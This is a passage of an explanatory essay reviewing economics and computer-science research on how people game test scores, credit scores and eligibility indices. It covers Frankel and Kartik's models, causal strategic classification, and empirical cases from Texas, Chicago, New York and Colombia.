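Spence's productive workers could set themselves apart because education was easier for them. This no longer works when agents differ in two ways and there is only one score. In the example above, gaining another point is easier for the student with a type of 70 than for the other student, but only up to a score of 75. Beyond that, the weaker student's gaming ability outweighs the stronger student's head start, so demanding even higher scores would only help the weaker student.

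The general model in *Muddled Information* doesn't need straight lines. As Frankel and Kartik summarise it, an agent chooses x to maximise

V(θ̂(x), s) − C(x; θ, g)

where θ̂(x) is the type that observers expect of somebody with a score of x, s stands for the stakes, V is the benefit of being thought a high type and C is the cost of the score. The example of the two students suggests roughly what V and C have to be like. A good reputation must matter more when the stakes are higher. A higher θ and a higher g must both make high scores cheaper, and g must become more important relative to θ as scores rise.

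Prendergast and Topel introduced the framework in 1996 to study firms whose supervisors have favourites. In these firms, giving workers a stronger incentive to make an effort can leave the firm knowing less about who suits the job. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) used a linear version to study managers who bias their financial reports, and Bénabou and Tirole (2006) used one to study people who do good deeds partly to look good. Frankel and Kartik later worked out general conditions under which stronger incentives make an action less informative.

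In the linear model, "less informative" means that the best straight-line prediction of θ has larger errors. Under the statistician David Blackwell's stricter standard, one signal is less informative than another only if nobody could do better with it, whatever decision they had to make. Frankel and Kartik point out that their result doesn't generally meet this standard unless θ and g are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

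The stricter claim can fail. Suppose, for example, that all types are between 60 and 70, half the students can't game, the other half have a g of 20, and m is 1. At a weight of 0.25, the gamers add 5 points, so a score of 67 may come from a type of 67 or 62. At a weight of 1, they add 20 points and all score between 80 and 90, so the university can see who gamed and subtract 20. But it can't act on this for long, because nobody would have a reason to add the 20 points if a student with 87 got the same scholarship as a student with 67.

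### Sceptical observers

*Muddled Information* models observers who estimate an agent's type as well as they can, and an agent who cares about that estimate. Nobody announces how much weight a score will carry. An observer who knows that people game their scores will discount high ones, which makes gaming less worthwhile.

In the linear case with θ and g uncorrelated, let b be the number of points by which an observer's estimate rises for each extra point of score. Agents respond to b just as they responded to β, and the best straight-line estimate then has a slope of 1/(1 + κ²b²). The two sides are in equilibrium when

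b = 1 / (1 + κ²b²)

For κ = 1 the solution is about 0.68, and R² happens to be the same number. Observers who took scores at face value would have a b of 1 and an R² of only 0.5, so their scepticism does help. It doesn't fully protect them from higher stakes, though. If the stakes double, κ is 2, and both b and R² fall to 0.5. (Observers might do better still by committing to a lower b than the scores justify, a possibility that belongs with the choice of weights.)

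### The harm done by extra observers

A score becomes more valuable to its owner when more people look at it. Frankel and Kartik show that giving more people access to it can therefore leave existing observers worse informed. This is an externality, a harm that one person's decision imposes on others, because new observers have no reason to consider what existing observers lose.

Lenders use credit scores to predict whether borrowers will repay, but *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) discusses how American car insurers also use them to calculate premiums, and how landlords use them too. A borrower who would not have bothered to improve a credit score for a slightly cheaper loan may do so when a flat and car insurance also depend on it.

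The equilibrium formula above can show how large the effect might be. Suppose κ is 1 when only the lender sees the score, each new observer also tries to estimate θ, and borrowers care equally about what each observer thinks. The stakes then rise in proportion to the number of observers.

| Observers | R² for each of them | Total spending on gaming (lender alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
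| 2 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 4.1 |

Each observer who joins makes the lender's information worse and leads borrowers to spend more on gaming. A privacy law that kept insurers and landlords from seeing credit scores would therefore help lenders and, by this measure, reduce waste. That isn't enough to make it a good law, because the excluded observers would lose information. When a second observer joins, its R² rises from 0 to 0.5, while the lender's falls by only 0.18. Whether the extra access is worthwhile depends on how much each of them needs the information and how much is wasted on gaming.

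Real borrowers can game their credit scores. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) gives the example of spreading one's spending over several credit cards, which lowers the share of each card's limit that the borrower uses. This improves the credit score without making the borrower any less likely to default. The paper also quotes Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, who worried in 2017 that credit scores might have changed in meaning because people were "working hard to get them up". This was one expert's impression, and he did not claim that landlords or insurers had caused any change.

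School tests are another of Frankel and Kartik's applications. If teachers use a test only to find out which pupils need extra help in maths, nobody gains much from a higher score, so there is little gaming and the results are close to the pupils' natural scores. If selective schools then ask for the same results, parents have a reason to pay for coaching, and a pupil who has learnt the tricks of the test may no longer get the help they need. In the model, the first outside observer reduces accuracy the most, with R² falling from almost 1 to 0.68 as κ rises from zero to 1. A separate test whose results stay with the teachers would avoid the problem but would mean more testing.

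### When everyone games equally well

The argument only works if agents differ in gaming ability. If everyone has the same g, then σg is zero, κ is zero and R² is 1 whatever the weight on the score. In Ball's version of the model, every agent adds the same number of points, and the observer subtracts them. An observer who didn't know how many points to subtract would overestimate everyone equally but still rank them correctly. The university that raised its cut-off from 70 to 90 was in this position.

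A heavily gamed score can therefore be more informative than a lightly gamed one. A university can still find the best applicants if they all take the same expensive coaching course, but it may not be able to if only a few of them know about an easy trick.

Even when everyone games equally well, a score can lose information if the test has a maximum, as most do. If everyone adds 20 points on a test marked out of 100, all applicants who would have scored 80 or more without gaming get 100, and the university can't use the score to tell its best applicants apart.

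An observer can also correct for part of the difference in gaming ability if it can see something related to that ability. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik note that American colleges may still adjust test scores for the neighbourhood of an applicant's high school, although in 2023 the Supreme Court stopped them from explicitly considering race. Suppose that neighbourhood explained three quarters of the variance in gaming ability and was unrelated to type. Within a neighbourhood, the standard deviation of g would be half as large, so κ would fall from 1 to 0.5. At a weight of 1, R² would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

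That is a big improvement, but the assumptions are generous. Neighbourhoods differ in school quality as well as in the supply of coaches, so a college that adjusts for coaching may also remove real differences in preparation. It may want to do this for other reasons, such as giving credit to students who have done well in a bad school. If the adjustment is large enough, families can gain by sending their child to school in a poorer neighbourhood, just as Danish families gained by using a relative's address.

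### When gaming ability is worth something

Higher stakes help an observer who wants to find people with high gaming ability. In the first table, the R² between score and gaming ability rises from 0 to 0.8 as the weight rises from 0 to 2. This would help an employer who was hiring someone to improve a website's search ranking and tested applicants by the rankings of their own websites.

Observers will more often care about both qualities. Suppose that a university wants to estimate (1 − w)θ + wg, where w is the importance it gives to gaming ability. The score is θ + mβg, so it matches what the university wants exactly, up to a constant factor, when

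mβ = w / (1 − w)

If w is a fifth, this happens when mβ is 0.25. Raising the stakes up to that point makes the score more informative, and raising them further makes it less so. For an observer who cares only about θ, w is zero, so any gaming makes the score less informative.

If the ability to prepare for exams also helps at university, this could explain why Brazil's high-stakes exam predicted success in college better than the low-stakes one. Differences in effort could also explain it. In the model, students with nothing at stake get their natural scores, but some real students will be bored and leave half the questions blank. Higher stakes would raise their scores by making them try, and the test would become a better measure of θ itself, at least until gaming distorted the scores more than the extra effort improved them.

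## How can gaming be told apart from real improvement?

The models so far assume that effort spent on raising a score leaves the type unchanged. That is plainly true of a Danish student who registers at an aunt's flat, but less clearly so of a student who spends a year preparing for an entrance exam. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests want three of them, which are teachers working harder, working more effectively and teaching more, and they don't want a fourth, cheating. The other three, reallocation, alignment and coaching, fall in between. They shift lessons towards the material a test covers or the form of its questions, and may well teach pupils something, though perhaps less than the rise in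 scores suggests.

### Improvement as a causal question

Suppose a research funder notices that 60% of projects with a pilot study succeed, compared with 40% of those without one, and that half of applicants run a pilot. Pilots may make projects better, or good researchers may simply tend to run them, and the funder's existing records would look the same either way. In the first case, rewarding pilots should raise the overall success rate from 50% towards 60%. In the second, the rate will stay at 50% and the extra pilots will be wasted effort.

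Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement in these causal terms:

improvement = average type after people respond to the rule − average type without the rule

The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. This definition applies to the population as a whole, so a rule that leads one applicant in ten to run a useful pilot and the other nine to polish their abstracts still counts as encouraging improvement, however much effort the polishing takes.

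An allocator might hope to prevent gaming by rewarding only features that cause quality. But a test score doesn't cause a student to be well prepared, and rewarding it can still lead students to study. Miller and colleagues show that it depends on the costs. To put numbers on their example, suppose each point on the test is worth 1 to a student, who adds a points of real preparation and b points to the score at a cost of

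½(a² + 1.25b² − ab)

The last term means that preparation makes points on the test easier to gain. The student does best by raising the score by one point and preparation by half a point, even though the university rewards only the score. Without the last term, the student would raise the score by 0.8 points and do no real preparation. If the sign of that term were reversed, so that test tricks and real study interfered with each other, rewarding the score would again raise it by one point but would lower preparation by half a point.

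So the allocator needs to know both what causes quality and how hard it is for people to make changes. Miller and colleagues prove that the allocator can't avoid the causal question. They consider a hypothetical method that uses only existing records and the difficulty of changing each feature, and that always finds a rule that encourages improvement if one exists. The method could be applied to two related quantities, such as pilot studies and project quality, with the input specifying that applicants can change only the first. If it finds a rule that raises quality, pilots must make projects better. If it finds none, they don't, assuming that somebody can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes in the right way. Repeating this for every related pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which generally can't be determined from records alone.

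They prove the same about outcome monotonicity, the assumption behind their earlier result on social burden. Nobody can construct costs that satisfy it without knowing which features affect the outcome. They don't claim that this knowledge is impossible to get, and a funder could find out whether pilots affect the outcome by paying for some at random.

### Scoring rules that make studying worthwhile

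Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the allocator knows what each kind of effort achieves, and ask when it can design a rule under which people choose the useful kind. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. Students can also cheat on the test or copy their homework from the internet, and an hour of either adds 3 points, but only to the mark it affects.

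For either piece of work alone, studying is the worse choice. But the teacher can choose how much each counts towards the final grade. If marks rise in proportion to effort, an hour adds this much to the grade:

| Weight on the test | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 |

Students do best by studying if the weight on the test is between a third and two thirds. To get the same marks as from an hour of studying, they would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for 40 minutes, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would earn the same marks and leave 12 minutes to spare, so no choice of weights would make studying their best option.

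The general result extends this to any number of activities and measures. If the agent can replace useful effort with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any measure, then no rule that rewards higher measures can encourage the useful effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the measures can encourage it, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give a fast method for finding the weights. They suggest that a review website could apply this by ranking restaurants on both reviews and number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both measures.

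*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites a similar finding, that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving takes less effort for the same gain than every way of gaming. In the classroom, studying meets this condition once the teacher has balanced the weights.

These results assume that all students face the same trade-offs. If a friend gives one student the answers, so that an hour of cheating adds 5 points, weights that lead everyone else to study may not work for that student. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that students keep trying to raise their grades until they run out of time. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers pass-or-fail rules, where people only need to be reasonably sure of passing, and allows for people who don't fully understand the rule or what their efforts achieve.

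An allocator with few prizes may also care more about who ends up qualified than about how much everyone improves. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, the allocator chooses which criteria to count so as to accept many qualified people and few unqualified ones. Suppose a funder accepts anyone with either a pilot study, which costs 0.6 of the grant's value, or an impressive abstract, which costs 0.2. Everyone will polish their abstract. If the funder stops counting abstracts, applicants with these costs will run a pilot instead, because it still costs less than the grant is worth. But good researchers for whom a pilot would cost more than the grant will get nothing.

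### Learning by changing the rule

An allocator that doesn't know what causes quality can learn this from how people respond to different rules. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who have taken a safety course. The course may make people drive better, or it may be that only careful drivers take it. To find out, the insurer can offer the discount to some customers and not to others, then compare the two groups' accident rates. The paper's method tests every feature at once by applying different rules to different parts of the population.

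An allocator may be able to tell gaming from real improvement by regularly updating its formula, without planning an experiment. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Cars will then stop predicting success, and the university will give them less weight in its next update. If it rewards grades and students respond by learning more, grades will continue to predict success. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how the updates are made, regular updating eventually identifies the features that affect success.

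This method fails when students cheat. If they respond to the weight on grades by copying each other's work, their grades rise without any learning, and the university may wrongly conclude that what grades normally measure is unimportant. Both methods also need data on how people turn out, and a university can't observe how rejected applicants would have done there. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that work of this kind has mostly dealt with rules that score people on a scale, whereas many real decisions are to accept or reject.

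### A second test in Texas

If pupils have really become better readers, they should also do better on a different reading test. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used this idea in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* to check the results of a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Pupils had to pass it to finish high school, and its results affected how the state judged teachers and principals and, in some cases, what they were paid. Scores had risen so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

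Klein and colleagues compared these gains with the state's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Schools have little reason to coach for it, because no rewards depend on it, teachers don't administer it to their own classes, and each pupil answers only some of the questions. Pupils may not try very hard on it, but this shouldn't affect the gains as long as their effort doesn't change over time.

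Between 1994 and 1998, Texan fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, and pupils in the rest of the country improved by about as much. In maths, Texan fourth graders made larger gains on the national test, of 0.25 to 0.43 over four years, and clearly outpaced the rest of the country, but their gains on the state test were much larger.

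The two tests also showed opposite trends in inequality. On the national test, the reading gap between white and black fourth graders was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On the state test, it was about half as large and had shrunk substantially. An official who relied on the state test might therefore have diverted help from pupils who still needed it.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texan schools, a few weeks after the state test. Among individual pupils, scores on the state maths test had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on another maths test. Among school averages, the correlation was 0.02, although the three other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. A school's average on the state maths test therefore barely predicted its average on the other maths test.

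One would expect this if schools differed a lot in how much they coached but each coached all its pupils about equally. Only about 8% of the variance in pupils' state maths scores was between schools, so coaching could ruin comparisons between schools while leaving comparisons between pupils mostly intact. But Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from these 20 schools, which were all in one part of Texas and weren't representative of the state.

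The statewide comparison is stronger evidence that the state test exaggerated progress, but it doesn't show why. Klein and colleagues find it plausible that schools spent a lot of time on narrow preparation, since the state published each year's questions and the next year's were very similar. Cheating or holding weak pupils back a year would produce a similar pattern. Some of the gains that didn't appear on the national test may also have been real, because the state test followed the Texan curriculum and pupils may have learnt things that the national test didn't cover.

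Another team at RAND, the research institute that published the study, had recently praised Texas's results on the national test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as in direct conflict, but Texas could do well on the national test compared with other states even if its own test greatly overstated how much its pupils had improved.

### Odd answers in Chicago

Some teachers raise scores by changing their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and which also had suspicious answers. For each pupil, they estimated how likely every possible answer was, given earlier scores and background. They then looked for four signs of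 cheating:

- many pupils gave the same answers to a block of consecutive questions
- answers across the whole test were unusually similar within the class
- answers were unusually similar on a few questions only
- pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Any of these can happen by chance or because of what a class has been taught. But large score jumps followed by falls were about equally common across most classes, regardless of their answers, and sharply more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Cheating was also more likely in low-achieving schools at risk of probation.

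The head of Chicago's schools then let Jacob and Levitt test their method, as they report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). In spring 2002, special staff retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original exam and closely guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this exam.

| Reason for the retest | Classrooms | Change in reading score | Change in maths score |
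|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 51 | −16.2 | a fall of over 10 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | −8.8 | a fall of over 10 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | −6.8 | no retest |
| Large gain without suspicious answers | 41 with the row below | a small rise | −3.3 |
| Random choice | 41 with the row above | −2.3 for both subjects together | −2.3 for both subjects together |

The comparison groups make this convincing, because classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept nearly all their gains on the retest. If the other classes had done worse only because their earlier scores were partly luck, or because pupils didn't try hard on a retest that didn't count, these classes should have done worse too. The school authorities opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

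The method can miss careful cheats. A teacher who changes a few answers for each pupil, and different ones each time, leaves fewer traces. Teachers can also use a published list of warning signs to learn what to avoid. Retests are also expensive. Jacob and Levitt thought about 200 classrooms cheated each year, but the budget allowed for no more than 120 retests, including those of the comparison groups.

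They conclude that their method can distinguish cheating from outstanding teaching. I am more cautious about its ability to identify outstanding teaching, because the retest was a different version of the same exam.

A class that had spent months practising the exam's format would have kept its gains too. Jacob and Levitt themselves cite evidence that much of the gain from high-stakes testing doesn't carry over to other tests of the same skills. The Texan and Chicagoan checks therefore detect different things:

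| What raised the score | Supervised retest on the same exam | A different test of the same skills |
|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | gain remains | gain remains |
| Practice in the exam's format | gain remains | gain shrinks |
| Teachers changing answers | gain disappears | gain disappears |

### Bunching in New York

When a lot depends on reaching a particular score, manipulation can leave too few people just below it and too many at or just above it. Economists call this *bunching*. Suppose the pass mark is 65, and the overall pattern of results suggests that 1,000 students should get each score from 60 to 65. If only 600 students get each score from 60 to 64, and 3,000 get 65, then somebody has probably moved 2,000 students up to the pass mark, or 40% of the 5,000 who should have fallen just short.

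In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to the Regents exams, which students in New York State take to finish high school. They used 1,629,910 exams that 514,632 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Teachers graded the exams at their own schools, and students needed 55 or 65 points to pass, depending on the diploma. Dee and colleagues estimated how many students should have got each score by fitting a smooth curve to the scores, leaving out those near the pass marks.

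By one estimate, teachers raised about 6% of all the exams to a pass mark, and about 44% of those close enough to it for a small change to matter. The effect was obvious even without a fitted curve, since students were 14 times as likely to get 65 in history as 64 (Andrews, 2016). Raising a score took little effort, because one extra point for an English essay typically added four points to the final score.

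Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated. In the university example, everyone with a natural score between 70 and 90 ended up with exactly 90. Students who really studied would bunch there too if they knew exactly how much study was enough. New York's students couldn't aim that precisely, because only the graders had the chart that converted marks into final scores.

Two reforms provide further evidence. In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading exams that had fallen just short, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools grade the exams, and the bunching disappeared. Students' knowledge is unlikely to have changed in this way at just these times.

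The teachers don't seem to have been protecting their own jobs. Dee and colleagues found that school accountability, performance pay and graduation rules didn't explain the pattern, and they think many teachers wanted to help students avoid the consequences of failing. This differs from the basic model, in which the person who games the score also wants the prize. A student's chances also depended on the school. At schools near the bottom of the range, teachers raised 24% of the scores that were just short, compared with almost 60% at schools near the top.

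Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate how a raised score affected students. It made them about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Students who failed had to study the material again, while those whose scores teachers had raised seem to have lacked the foundation for harder courses. So the manipulation also changed what students knew somewhat, because it removed a reason to learn.

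The method can only find manipulation near a threshold. If a teacher gives every favourite student five extra points, the whole curve shifts smoothly and there is no bunching. The method also gives an estimate for a group of exams, and can't show which of the students who scored 65 earned that score.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

Colombia used a poverty index to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Officials interviewed households about their homes, education, income and family, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003.

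The central government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 the records show a sharp drop in the number of people just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over time. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the index from the recorded answers, it mostly matched the recorded score. In most places, therefore, the false information must have been in the answers, since overwriting the final score would have produced a mismatch.

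They also looked for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. About 97% of them were below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with an index of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same interview supervisor and data-entry clerk, which suggests that officials invented the answers.

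Camacho and Conover calculated the index from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody could gain from a low result, and found no jump at 47. If families had changed their lives to qualify, for example by earning less, the jump should have appeared in these surveys too. This check works like the second test in Texas, although the surveys covered at most about 20,000 households and could have missed a small change.

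Politics seems to explain at least part of the manipulation. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appears to have been smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Before officials had the formula, many voters thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around elections. Once voters understood that they needed a low index, local politicians had a reason to provide one. The differences between places are correlations, so they are weaker evidence of motive than the jump is of manipulation.

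### Treatments that move patients up the list

Gaming may also be a real action that does harm. Priority for an organ can depend on how intensively doctors are treating a patient, on the assumption that the sickest patients get the most intensive treatment. A transplant centre can then move a patient up the list by giving a treatment that the patient doesn't need. The record of the treatment is accurate, but it no longer shows how sick the patient is.

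Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2025), in *Rationing through Classification*, model this choice. Overtreating one patient reduces everyone else's chance of an organ. If a centre treats all the patients in a region, this loss falls entirely on its own patients, but if it treats only a tenth of them, most of the loss falls on its rivals' patients. In the simpler cases of the model, overtreatment therefore increases with the number of competing centres. They cite a 2018 study by Parker and colleagues, which found more overtreatment of heart patients in regions with more centres.

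If doctors considered only medical need, the number of rival centres shouldn't affect how they treat patients. But regions with many centres may also differ in their patients or in what their doctors consider good practice. A change in the priority rules would be a better test, because patients' illnesses don't change on the day a new rule takes effect. If treatments changed immediately, doctors would probably be responding to the rule, although some might take it as medical advice.

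The German liver scandal is poor evidence of how common gaming is. The fall in donations that followed may indicate how much trust was lost, but it doesn't measure how many livers went to the wrong patients.

### What coaching teaches

Coaching for admissions tests is harder to judge than any of these cases, because nobody falsifies anything and the student may learn something useful. A trial that offered coaching to randomly chosen students could show how many points it adds to their scores, but not how many of those points came from gaming rather than real improvement.

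To find out, researchers would have to follow the students to university. Suppose that, among uncoached students, a test score ten points higher goes with university grades 0.4 higher. If coaching adds ten points to the score and raises later grades by 0.4, it has improved students as much as their scores suggest. If their grades don't rise, the ten points were gaming. If their grades rise by 0.1, that might seem to show that a quarter of the gain was real.

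Even this could be wrong, for the reason Miller and colleagues give. Students with high natural scores may also be more diligent or have more support at home, so not all of the 0.4 comes from what the test measures. If better preparation by itself raises grades by only 0.2 for every ten points, half of the gain from coaching was real.

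## How much weight should a rule give a score that can be gamed?

An allocator that knows some of the differences between scores come from gaming still has to decide how much weight to give the scores. Frankel and Kartik study this choice in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, using the scholarship model. A student with type θ and gaming ability g scores θ + mβg when the score has weight β. The university wants each scholarship to match the student's type, so it tries to minimise the average squared difference between the two. It doesn't count what students spend on gaming.

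Suppose that θ and g are uncorrelated, and that the university sets β₀ so that scholarships are right on average. Its loss, as a share of the variance of types, is then

L(β) = (1 − β)² + κ²β⁴

The first term is the error from relying too little on the score. It equals 1 when β is 0 and every student gets the same scholarship. The second term is the error from gaming. It rises steeply with β because students add more points and each added point is worth more money.

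### Three rules

A naive university looks at scores from a time when nothing depended on them. Those scores equal the students' types, so the university sets β to 1, and students start gaming. With κ = 1, the case that Frankel and Kartik work through, the loss is then 1, the same as if the university had ignored the test.

Once the university sees how its students turn out, it notices that scores no longer predict type as they used to. The best straight-line prediction of type from the new scores has a slope of 1/(1 + κ²β²), or 0.5. If the university adopts 0.5 as its new weight, students game less, and the next year's data have a slope of 0.8. Further updates give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight settles at about 0.68. This is a *fixed point*, a weight that is the best response to the data it produces. Sceptical observers who never announce a rule arrive at the same weight. The loss is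 now about 0.32.

A university with commitment can do better by choosing the weight that minimises L(β), which allows for the students' response. The equations for the two weights differ only by a factor of 2:

fixed point: κ²β³ + β = 1

best rule with commitment: 2κ²β³ + β = 1

With κ = 1, the best weight is about 0.59 and the loss is about 0.29. The table assumes that types have a standard deviation of 10 points.

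| Rule | Weight, β | Loss | Typical error, in points | Spending on gaming (naive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 5.6 | 0.47 |
| Best with commitment | 0.59 | 0.29 | 5.4 | 0.35 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. Commitment reduces the typical error only from 5.6 points to 5.4, although it also cuts spending on gaming by a quarter. If θ and g are uncorrelated, the formula implies that commitment improves on the fixed point by at most about 0.04 of the variance, for any κ.

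But a university that keeps updating its rule may never reach the fixed point. If κ is above 2, the weight swings back and forth. With κ = 3, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13 instead of settling at the fixed point of 0.40.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a more extreme case with three measured behaviours, where half the population can game ten times as easily as the other half. A standard rule has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. After a thousand updates, the error still alternates between about 1,100 and 8,400. A rule that allows for gaming from the start has an error of about 7. They chose the simulation's settings to show how bad things can get, so the results are an illustration, not an estimate.

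### Why underusing a score can help

A university can make better decisions by deliberately underusing its information. At the fixed point, it makes the best possible use of the scores it gets, so cutting their weight slightly does little harm. But even a slight cut reduces gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. For small cuts, the gain grows in proportion to the cut, while the loss grows with its square.

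The table starts from the fixed point of 0.68, again with κ = 1.

| New weight | Gain from better information | Loss from underusing it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.0064 | 0.0004 | 0.0060 |
| 0.58 | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| 0.48 | 0.129 | 0.133 | −0.004 |

The smallest cut gains sixteen times as much as it loses. By 0.48 the university has cut too much and is slightly worse off than at the fixed point.

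Frankel and Kartik describe this argument for a small cut as intuitive once one understands the setting. They found it harder to prove that the best weight overall is below the fixed point, because there can be several fixed points and the loss isn't always bowl-shaped.

### The temptation to use the whole score

The best rule, a weight of 0.59, is hard to keep to. Students game less under it than at the fixed point of 0.68, so the slope of type on score rises to about 0.74. Once the scores arrive, the university could cut its loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by raising the weight to 0.74. If students expect it to do so, they will game more from the start, and the university will end up back at 0.68.

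Frankel and Kartik give a simpler model in an appendix, where everyone has the same cost of gaming and the score takes only two values. Suppose students either pass or fail a test. Half are well prepared and pass without gaming, and the university wants to give them a full scholarship, worth 1. It wants to give the other half nothing. They would fail without gaming, but they can game the test and pass at a cost of 0.3.

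| Rule | Passing pays | Failing pays | Who passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 | everyone | 0.50 |
| Fixed point | 0.5 | 0 | everyone | 0.25 |
| Best with commitment | 0.65 | 0.35 | only the well prepared | 0.12 |

Under the naive rule, the university gives everybody a full scholarship. At the fixed point, it knows that passing is no evidence of preparation, so it pays everyone who passes the average of what they deserve. A student who would otherwise fail still gains by gaming, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. With commitment, the university makes the difference between passing and failing just small enough that nobody gains by gaming. The test then shows who is well prepared, but the university still has to pay the unprepared students 0.35, because if it paid them nothing, next year's students would game again.

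Commitment matters more here than in the linear case. It halves the loss, because the fixed point destroys all the information in the test.

### When the advice weakens or reverses

Commitment is less valuable when gaming ability and type are positively correlated, as is likely among students, and more valuable when they are negatively correlated. The table again sets κ to 1.

| Correlation of θ and g | Weight at the fixed point | Best weight | Loss at the fixed point | Loss at the best weight |
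|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.529 | 0.430 |

A shopping platform whose worst sellers buy the most fake reviews therefore has more reason to discount its ratings than a university has to discount its test. In an extreme case, with a correlation of −0.99 and a κ of 0.26, the fixed point has a weight of 3.5 and a loss of 0.69, while the best rule has a weight of 1.6 and a loss of 0.01.

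A weight above 1 makes sense when good sellers game least and there is little gaming overall, because gaming then narrows the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings, and the extra weight widens it again. Frankel and Kartik prove that even then the best weight is below every positive fixed point.

The advice can reverse if the allocator also values gaming ability, g. Suppose a university wants scholarships to match (1 − w)θ + wg, where θ and g are uncorrelated and m = 1. It should choose a weight below the fixed point if w is less than about 0.38. If w is larger, it should choose a weight above the fixed point, because a higher weight makes the score better evidence of g.

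The allocator may also care about effort. A teacher who wants pupils to study should give a test more weight than accuracy alone would justify. A government that cares about the time people waste gaming its eligibility rules should give the score less weight. Neither motive changes the fixed point, because once people have made their effort, the allocator only wants to match its decisions to their types.

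### Rival universities can't commit

A single university among many has little influence on how much students game. If all the others use the fixed-point weight of 0.68 and one small university cuts its weight to 0.59, students game as much as before. That university then makes worse use of the same scores, and its loss rises from 0.318 to 0.330.

If all of them cut their weight to 0.59, each would have a loss of 0.289. But each could then reduce its own loss to 0.258 by quietly using 0.74, and if they all reasoned like this, they would return to 0.68. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by not cooperating even though everyone would gain from cooperation.

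Frankel and Kartik accept this objection and interpret the fixed point as what a competitive market will produce. Their best rule is then one that a government could impose, or that the universities could agree on if the law let them. They suggest that admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more. Their advice applies more directly to Google's treatment of websites or Amazon's treatment of reviews, because people game those scores specifically to please one company.

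Market power makes it worthwhile for a monopolist to give the score less weight. It doesn't by itself make a promise to do so credible, because the monopolist is still tempted to use the whole score.

### Hiding the details in a single score

Ball studies a partial substitute for commitment. In his model, an intermediary such as the credit-scoring company FICO combines several features of each borrower into a score. A bank sees only the score and then makes whatever decision seems best. The intermediary wants that decision to be as accurate as possible and, unlike the bank, can commit to a formula.

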